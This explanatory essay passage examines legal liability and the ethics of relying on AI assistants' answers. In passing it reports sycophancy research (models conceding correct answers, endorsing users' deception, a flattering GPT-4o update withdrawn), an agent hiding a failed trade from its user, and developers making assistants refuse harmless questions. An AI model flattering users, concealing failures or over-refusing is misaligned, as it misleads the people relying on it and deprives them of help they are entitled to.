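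English law has long required negotiators to correct statements that stop being true. In *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), a doctor selling his practice told the buyers it brought in £2,000 a year. He then fell ill, and by the time they signed the contract four months later, his income had almost vanished. The Court of Appeal let the buyers cancel because he had not told them. An AI company that learns of a false answer is in a similar position towards the next person who asks, and the court in Hamm was unsympathetic to a company that could have prevented an obvious error before launch. Whether the company must also find and warn the people who have already received the answer is much less certain. It often has their email addresses and a record of the conversation, so warning them would take less effort than it would for a newspaper to warn its readers. But searching millions of private conversations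 for one mistake raises obvious objections.

### Enforcement against false claims of accuracy

American authorities have acted against companies that exaggerated how accurate their AI was. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sold hospitals a product for summarising patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general's office concluded that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces agreed to explain what its accuracy figures mean and how it calculates them, and to tell customers about known risks of using its products. It paid no penalty and denied doing anything wrong.

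The claim would have been very hard to substantiate. By a standard rule of thumb, a tester who finds no errors in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. To support a rate of one in 100,000, a tester would have had to review about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. The company also gets to decide which errors count as "severe".

The Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the Commission, the company had developed the underlying model for academic text, and an independent test on general writing found 53% accuracy, barely better than chance. The advertised figure was therefore of little use to someone checking other kinds of text. The order, which became final in August 2025, forbids accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires the company to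 notify customers.

Both cases settled, so no court ruled on how much evidence a company needs. Neither settlement compensated any listeners. The cases still help future claimants, because a company that publishes an accuracy figure invites people to rely on it and will have to produce the tests behind it.

### Proposals for a duty to tell the truth

Some scholars want the law to regulate the answers themselves. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. They chose this standard partly because the law on lying depends on intention, which is hard to establish in a machine. They also distinguish honesty from truthfulness. An honest system asserts only what it believes, but its beliefs can be false, so they want developers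 to answer for falsehoods as well. Independent bodies would test systems before release and judge disputed statements afterwards.

This standard is attractive because it depends on what the system could have known, which tests can partly show. Its weakness is that it needs a body to judge disputed statements. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a government or company could capture that body and use it for censorship. The risk is small for statements about train times and drug doses, and much greater for statements about the causes of a war. A developer who faces penalties for falsehoods but none for silence may also make its system refuse to discuss difficult subjects.

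In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) examine European law and find that such duties exist only for particular professions, sectors and platforms. They are concerned about "careless speech", which they describe as confident answers with small inaccuracies, missing context or one-sided emphasis. They argue that this speech slowly damages science, education and public debate. They propose that developers have a duty to build models that tell the truth, with open and democratic procedures for working out what that requires.

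Existing law mostly misses this kind of harm, because a claim for misrepresentation requires a listener who lost something. The proposed duty is also hard to enforce for this reason, since it is unclear who would sue or how a court would measure the loss. A regulator could enforce it, but would need a standard for answers that are misleading without being false. The calibration tests don't provide one, because they require questions with agreed answers.

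In the United States, a general duty would also face First Amendment challenges. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals, and a majority of the justices rejected the idea that false statements lose protection merely because they are false. Courts have not settled whether an assistant's answers count as protected speech. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, so a law requiring companies to prove their claims about an assistant's accuracy, sources and limits would be much easier to defend than one punishing the assistant's false answers.

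## The ethics of taking an AI system's word, and where it differs from a human adviser

Even if a company is honest about its assistant's accuracy, users must still decide how far to take the assistant's word. Philosophers have long asked a similar question about people, because most of what anyone knows comes from testimony, or being told things by others. A review of Richard Moran's book *The Exchange of Words* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews begins with an everyday case in which Sang-Hee tells the reviewer that a store closes early tonight, and the reviewer believes her and changes plans. Philosophers disagree about why her saying so is a good reason to believe it, and their disagreement matters for AI.

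### Evidence and assurance

On the evidence view, Sang-Hee's remark is a sign that the store closes early, much as a falling barometer is a sign of rain. People in her position are usually right about closing times, so the reviewer has good grounds to believe her. How strong those grounds are depends on how often she has been right before.

Moran defends the assurance view in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005). He argues that a speaker gives the listener a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence, because she openly takes responsibility for the truth of what she says. Suppose Sang-Hee works at the store and the reviewer had merely seen her pull down the shutters at five. That would be good evidence, but if she was only testing the shutters, the reviewer could not complain of being misled. Edward Hinchman argues similarly in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* that someone who tells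 you something invites your trust, and so takes on part of the responsibility for what you believe.

AI answers fit easily into the evidence view but less easily into the assurance view. If an assistant is right about fares 98% of the time, its answer is good evidence about a fare, whether or not the software means anything by it. For assurance, Moran thinks a speaker must freely and consciously take responsibility for the truth of what they say, and it isn't obvious that a program that calculates the next word does this. The company behind the program could take that responsibility instead.

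The law draws on both views. In *Hedley Byrne*, the judges asked whether the bank had assumed responsibility for its answer, which is close to Moran's idea. To decide whether a listener was entitled to rely on a statement, judges mostly consider evidence, such as the speaker's expertise and any warning signs. If an AI assistant is very accurate but its developer refuses all responsibility, its users have good evidence but no assurance. They may be right to believe it, but they have nobody to turn to when it is wrong.

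Some philosophers think a listener can be justified in believing a speaker without any evidence about the speaker. Tyler Burge, for example, holds that people may accept what others tell them unless they have stronger reasons not to. Alvin Goldman (a philosopher, not the law professor who wrote about *Walters*) does not reject this principle in *Experts* (2001), but he gives an example of how quickly a listener can lose that justification. You are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. You may reasonably believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. Frederick Riehl was in much the same position when ChatGPT summarised a legal complaint after telling him that it could not open the document.

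### Trusting a person and relying on a machine

Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguishes trusting others from merely relying on them. She uses "relying" more broadly than lawyers do, for any dependence on how someone will behave. Trust depends on another person's good will, while mere reliance needs only their dependable habits or their fear of getting caught. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them.

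An AI system has dependable habits, but no one has established that it has good will, so on Baier's account its users can rely on it without trusting it. But they both rely on and trust the company that developed it, like the customers in Baier's example, who rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profits to keep poisoned food off the shelves and also trust him to want them unharmed. A user who complains that an assistant betrayed her is describing either a disappointment with software or, if the company misled her about it, a betrayal by the company.

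Baier adds that people can fail those who trust them by doing more than they were trusted to do. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if she meant well. A furniture shop's chatbot that offers advice on ibuprofen similarly goes beyond its job.

People also have to depend on experts whose reasons they cannot check. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) admits he believes relativity physics is correct even though he cannot follow the mathematics. He argues that such a belief is rational if you have good reasons to think the expert has good reasons for it. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Hardwig even holds that a patient faced with conflicting medical opinions should not read up on the problem and diagnose himself.

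Hardwig also claims that the layperson in these cases has no evidence for the belief, only evidence about the expert. Ben Almassi disputes this in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, arguing that a good reason to believe the expert should count as evidence. On either account, the layperson's belief is only as good as the reasons for choosing that expert.

Hardwig's argument extends to AI only if it meets his condition that a chain of people relying on one another must end with somebody who has the evidence. When an assistant correctly reports a cardiology guideline, the chain ends with the researchers who ran the trials. When it invents a fare rule, nobody in the chain has evidence for it, though the two answers look alike to the user. Scott Winters, the pastor who followed ChatGPT's recovery plan, could say that he deferred to an expert, and OpenAI could say that he attempted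 the amateur diagnosis Hardwig warned against. Which description is better depends on what reasons he had to think the system could diagnose him.

### Goldman's five tests

Goldman asks how a novice who cannot judge a subject directly might choose between two experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence, and each also helps in judging an AI system.

The novice can listen to the experts' arguments. She usually can't tell whether their premises are true, but she may notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves objections unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of expertise, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. Such replies from a language model are almost no evidence of it, since the model can write a smooth defence of either side in seconds.

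Having two models debate each other seems to help more. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), models debated questions about a text that the human judges had not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. The debaters could quote the text and a program verified their quotations, which gave the judges some solid facts that an ordinary user comparing two confidently worded paragraphs about tenancy law would lack.

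Goldman's next kind of evidence is agreement from other experts, which he thinks people easily overrate. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion. Agreement counts only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Language models learn from much of the same text, and developers train some of them on other models' answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models guessing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them.

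Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement too, because an examiner who passes a candidate confirms that they know what established experts think a candidate should. This works for people partly because their skills go together, so a doctor who has passed her exams has usually also learned to question a patient. But a model can pass the same exams and still leave its users no better off, as the Oxford study of medical assistants found. Approval for a particular task, such as finding bleeds on brain scans, is therefore a better credential for an AI system than a high mark in a general exam.

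The novice should also look for interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The insurance agent who advised the doctors in *Neonatology* earned a commission. An AI system doesn't, but its developer has commercial interests and can build them into every answer. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is the hardest to detect, because asking another expert doesn't expose it. If every developer trains its assistant to please people, a user can't detect the flattery by comparing assistants.

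Goldman thinks past results may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Most people cannot work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. If an astronomer repeatedly gets such predictions right, novices can therefore confirm the astronomer's expertise without sharing it.

AI systems suit this test well because a tester can ask them thousands of questions with settled answers. The tester has to be careful, though, because the answers may have been in the model's training data, which would be like testing an astronomer on an eclipse that has already happened. A user's own experience is a weaker record, because people often discover a wrong answer only after it has harmed them. Goldman also suggests that novices can give some credit to people trained by a proven expert. A new version of a model deserves less of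 this credit, because it can be worse than the old one on a particular subject.

### Whether an AI system can assert anything

Testimony normally begins with an assertion, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems can make one. Cappelen and Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that they can. They start from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. Answering a question implies knowing something, they argue, and knowing implies believing, so they conclude that such systems are full linguistic and cognitive agents. They reject the objection that the system is "just" predicting words, arguing that describing how it works does not settle what the whole system can do.

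Butlin and Viebahn argue in *AI Assertion* (2025) that an entity can assert only if its output has the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. Further training for accuracy may give its output that function, but the model still fails the second requirement, because people cannot penalise it for a falsehood as they would a liar.

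Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne take a middle position in *Chatting with Bots* (2024). They classify a chatbot's statements as "proto-assertions", drawing on how children gradually learn to make assertions.

Butlin and Viebahn hold that a speaker must be open to sanctions to assert anything. This is doubtful as a definition, since a hermit with no money and no reputation can surely still assert that it is raining. But it does identify what the listener lacks when an AI answer turns out to be false, which is a speaker who can be sanctioned, and that matters most to someone who has lost money. Whether or not an AI assistant can assert anything, it cannot pay compensation, and a court can treat its words as the company's statement. On the evidence view, users can learn from it in either case, so neither they nor the courts need to wait for philosophers to agree.

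### How much care a listener owes

A user who risks only her own money on an unchecked answer may be foolish, but she wrongs nobody else. Her responsibility is greater when other people bear the risk. The Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner who had doubts about an old ship, talked himself out of them and sent it to sea full of emigrants, who drowned. The owner sincerely believed the ship was sound, but Clifford held him guilty because he had no right to that belief on the evidence he had. Clifford would have held him equally guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

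An AI assistant can make it easier to stifle doubts as Clifford's shipowner did. An owner who types "surely she can manage one more voyage?" invites a yes. If he keeps rephrasing the question until he gets one, he is as much to blame as Clifford's shipowner, and possibly more, because he ignored the warnings in the earlier answers.

The same reasoning applies to a parent who asks about a child's dose or a landlord who asks whether he may evict a family. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) applies it to publication. Someone who asks a language model for a list of another person's crimes should expect that it may invent some, and should take reasonable steps to verify them before publishing. Ayres and Balkin thought models were not yet good enough for users to rely on such output, but that some eventually might be. Models have improved greatly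 since then, and a user may now need less care with routine facts. An accusation of crime still needs checking, because the person accused did not agree to the risk that it is false.

People who rely on an AI system also have a responsibility to keep developing their own judgment. A trainee solicitor who lets an AI assistant answer every question may get good answers for a year without learning to recognise a bad one. Hardwig is right that people must depend on experts, but some trainees still have to learn enough to become experts themselves.

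### What a company owes when it invites trust

In *The possibility of sustaining trust*, Baier (1994) calls it uncontroversial that betraying trust one has encouraged is a grave moral wrong. A developer encourages trust when it compares its assistant to an expert and gives it a warm, attentive manner. If the developer then points an injured user to a clause against relying on the answers, it refuses the trust it encouraged.

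Baier also suggests that people should have some chance to accept or reject others' trust, and to warn those who trust them too much. A human adviser may not know that a stranger is relying on a casual remark. An AI company has less excuse for not knowing, because users often reveal their reliance in the conversation. If someone writes "I've stopped taking the tablets, as you suggested", the assistant should respond to that at once, and the company should have designed it to do so.

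The companies' best defence is correct. They offer cheap help to millions of people who could never afford an adviser, and it would be unfair to call every mistake a betrayal. A company that tests its system, advertises only what the tests support and still gives a wrong answer has disappointed its user, as Kant might have disappointed the neighbours who set their clocks by his daily walk. It betrays her if it encouraged more trust than it had grounds for, or if it knew the answer was wrong and let her go on believing it.

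### Deceit and the missing state of mind

The law makes a similar distinction between negligence and deceit. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords held that a speaker commits fraud only by making a false statement knowingly, without believing it, or recklessly, not caring whether it is true. Young (2026) writes in *When chatbots mislead* that traditional principles of misrepresentation depend on human intention and agency, and that autonomous AI challenges both.

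For deceit, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers the state of mind of the people behind the AI system. Enyo Law quotes its statement that a developer or user can be liable only if they either intended the AI to produce the false output or were reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it. According to A&O Shearman, nobody needs to have reviewed the particular answer, but people must have been sufficiently involved in the system's parameters, objectives or deployment.

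Suppose a car dealer tells its chatbot to say every car has a clean history. On the Taskforce's approach, the dealer commits deceit, even if no employee ever reads the conversations. A dealer that tells the chatbot to reassure buyers about accidents, but gives it no repair records, is arguably reckless. If the chatbot invents a clean history despite careful instructions to use only the records, nobody has deceived the buyer, and she would have to sue for negligence or breach of contract instead.

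This approach reserves the charge of fraud for dishonest people, which seems right. Its weakness is that a large company may divide the work so that no single person knows enough to be dishonest.

Ayres and Balkin instead propose that the law judge AI programs, which they call "risky agents without intentions", by objective standards. Courts already apply such standards to people in two ways. They sometimes ascribe an intention, for example by treating someone who was certain that harm would follow as having intended it. A court could similarly presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Courts also often consider only whether someone behaved reasonably, whatever they were thinking. Ayres and Balkin would apply that standard to the people who design and deploy AI, even where a human speaker would be liable only for knowledge or recklessness.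 Their guiding principle is that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. A company that used AI for a trustee's work would therefore owe a trustee's high standard of care.

Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that a program lacks the fear of punishment that helps justify requiring a guilty state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a man accused of making threats had some awareness of how his words would come across, partly because people who fear punishment may censor themselves. But a program's developer does fear punishment, and may respond by making the program refuse harmless questions. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not excuse human defamers merely because audiences want to hear them. That reply is convincing about false answers, but less so about the true answers users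 lose when an assistant refuses too much.

Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal to defamation and copyright, not to misrepresentation. It would add little to a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which already uses an objective standard. That standard is a good basis for compensation but a poor one for a finding of fraud, because in a deceit claim it would let the car buyer win without proving that anyone was dishonest. The dealer would then face the harsher consequences of fraud, such as losing any reduction in damages for the buyer's own carelessness, even if the mistake was honest.

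Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would let courts treat some AI conduct as intentional in itself, without making AI systems legal persons. They propose a set of factors for deciding when to do so, and draw on experiments in which autonomous agents persisted in pursuing goals and developed strategies. Their approach fits an agent that hides a failed trade from its user much better than a chatbot that gets a fare wrong. Ramakrishnan could reach a similar result through negligence, since his proposed duty covers models that behave much like serious human wrongdoers.

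### Licences, discipline and reputation

A human adviser who misleads a client can lose a licence, a career and the respect of colleagues. The barrister in *Ayinde* had to answer to her regulator, but nobody could have disciplined a chatbot for inventing the same cases. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan writes that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders, whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act without any legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable human who is responsible for it. Rajagopalan concludes that making AI systems legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient to solve this problem.

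The threat of discipline also gives listeners a reason to believe an adviser. A client who knows nothing about her solicitor can still reason that he would not risk his career by inventing a court deadline, but she can't reason this way about a language model.

Someone relying on an AI system can reason about the company behind it, which stands to lose customers and may have to pay damages if the system misleads people. Developers can also change a model's behaviour directly through training, whereas professional discipline usually comes after the harm and reaches only a few offenders. Both are good reasons to trust the system, but they give the company only a weak incentive to get any single answer right. One badly misled client can ruin a small law firm, while one bad answer hardly affects a developer whose assistant gives billions.

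A state can partly fill this gap by licensing an AI system for a particular task. In January 2026, Utah announced an agreement that lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew certain prescriptions. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system worked alone. This review resembles the supervision of a newly qualified doctor, and the state can end the agreement if the results are poor.

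### Answers that follow the user's wishes

The Oxford study found that two people who described the same brain bleed in similar words could get opposite advice. A user's hopes can also change an answer. Researchers call this sycophancy, and it was severe in early assistants. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues challenged several assistants with remarks such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes on 98% of questions.

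Companies have a commercial reason to tolerate some sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much, and said that a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but users still like being agreed with.

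Human advisers also flatter their clients, and the law can treat that as carelessness or worse. But a solicitor who told a landlord and his tenant that each was clearly in the right would soon be in trouble. An AI assistant can tell both of them this without anyone noticing, because the two users never compare their conversations.

In court, the company will argue that the user led the assistant to its answer. This is a good argument if the user rejected four unwelcome replies before accepting the fifth, but a poor one if she only showed which answer she hoped for, because nearly everyone who asks for advice hopes for a particular answer, and a competent adviser allows for that.

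Sycophancy is easier to detect in a model than in a person. A tester can ask a model the same question in 50 different tones and compare the answers, whereas a solicitor would become suspicious. A user seeking advice on a dispute can run a simpler test by opening a new conversation and describing the dispute as if she were her opponent. If the assistant agrees with whichever side she presents as her own, its answers don't help her judge who is right.

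### Errors that everyone shares

Suppose 10,000 people each want to know whether a certain benefit is taxable, and every adviser, human or AI, has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. On average, 100 people will receive a wrong answer, whether they ask 10,000 different human advisers or one AI model. If the human advisers' errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so the number of wrong answers will almost always fall between 70 and 130. If the model gives everyone the same answer, there is a 99% chance that nobody receives a wrong answer and a 1% chance that all 10,000 do, so the standard deviation is about 995.

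Most real systems lie between these extremes. If *n* people each face a chance *p* of an error, and errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of the total number of errors is *np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. With 10,000 people and a 1% chance of error, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 10 to about 100. When many people rely on the same system, even a slight tendency to share errors therefore makes the total much more variable.

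None of this changes the risk for somebody who asks only once, which is 1% in every case. It does change what she gains from a second opinion. Goldman proves this with likelihood ratios. Suppose that the tax question has a yes-or-no answer, that both are equally likely at the start, and that each adviser is 99% accurate. The first adviser's "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of "yes" by 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99. If a second adviser also answers "yes", the odds change again by this factor:

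P(second says yes | first says yes, and yes is right) ÷ P(second says yes | first says yes, and yes is wrong)

If the second adviser copies the first, both probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1. The table gives the result for other second advisers who agree with the first.

| Second adviser | Factor | Chance that the agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always copies the first | 1 | 1% |
| Repeats half of the first adviser's errors | About 2 | About 0.5% |
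| Makes independent errors | 99 | About 0.01% |

A second opinion from the same model is usually close to the top row. Given Kim and colleagues' findings, one from a different company's model may be closer to the middle row than the bottom one. A user who wants an independent check should consult an official source or ask a person who has not used the same assistant.

Disagreement among a model's answers is a more useful sign than agreement. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) described in *Nature* a way to detect some hallucinations by asking a model the same question several times and measuring how much the meaning of its answers varies. The method catches details that the model makes up differently each time, but not a mistake that it has learned and repeats consistently. If 10,000 people asked the same question, such a mistake would mislead all of them.

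Human experts share errors too. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised that children at high risk of allergies should not eat peanuts until the age of three. A trial published in 2015 found that about 17% of high-risk children who avoided peanuts became allergic to them, compared with about 3% of those who ate them from infancy. A parent who asked ten American paediatricians in 2001 might have heard the same bad advice from all of them. People and models therefore differ only in how widely they share errors, although the difference is large where most people use the same few models.

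### Where an AI system is easier to judge

A shared error is also easier to find. If 100 advisers each make a different mistake, someone has to find each one separately, whereas a single test can reveal a mistake that a model repeats to everyone. Testers can also measure a model's error rate far more precisely than a person's. If a model gets 1% of 10,000 questions wrong, its true error rate on such questions is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. Few professionals would agree to answer even 100 questions, and one mistake in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to more than 5%. The model's measured error rate is useful only if the test questions resemble those that people really ask, with the same omissions and leading phrases.

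A conversation with an AI assistant also usually leaves an exact record, so a judge does not have to choose between two people's memories, as with an unrecorded telephone call. However, the company often controls that record.

A developer can correct an error for all its users at once, so it has less excuse for leaving the error in place. After the peanut trial, by contrast, the new advice had to reach paediatricians and parents one by one. A developer's correction may still fail when a user phrases the question differently, or may introduce a new mistake, and it doesn't help people who have already acted on the wrong answer.

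The law could discourage companies from using these advantages. The UK Taskforce suggests that a company whose software updates address known risks may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care. A&O Shearman find this somewhat surprising, because it seems to penalise careful companies. They think other risks will outweigh this disincentive, since a company that doesn't update its software may breach any duty it does owe and will probably face more claims.

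Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. For example, a company that measures how often its assistant misstates drug doses creates a document that an injured patient's lawyer could use against it. He therefore wants regulation that empowers the government or independent experts to make sure developers investigate these risks properly before anyone has to sue.
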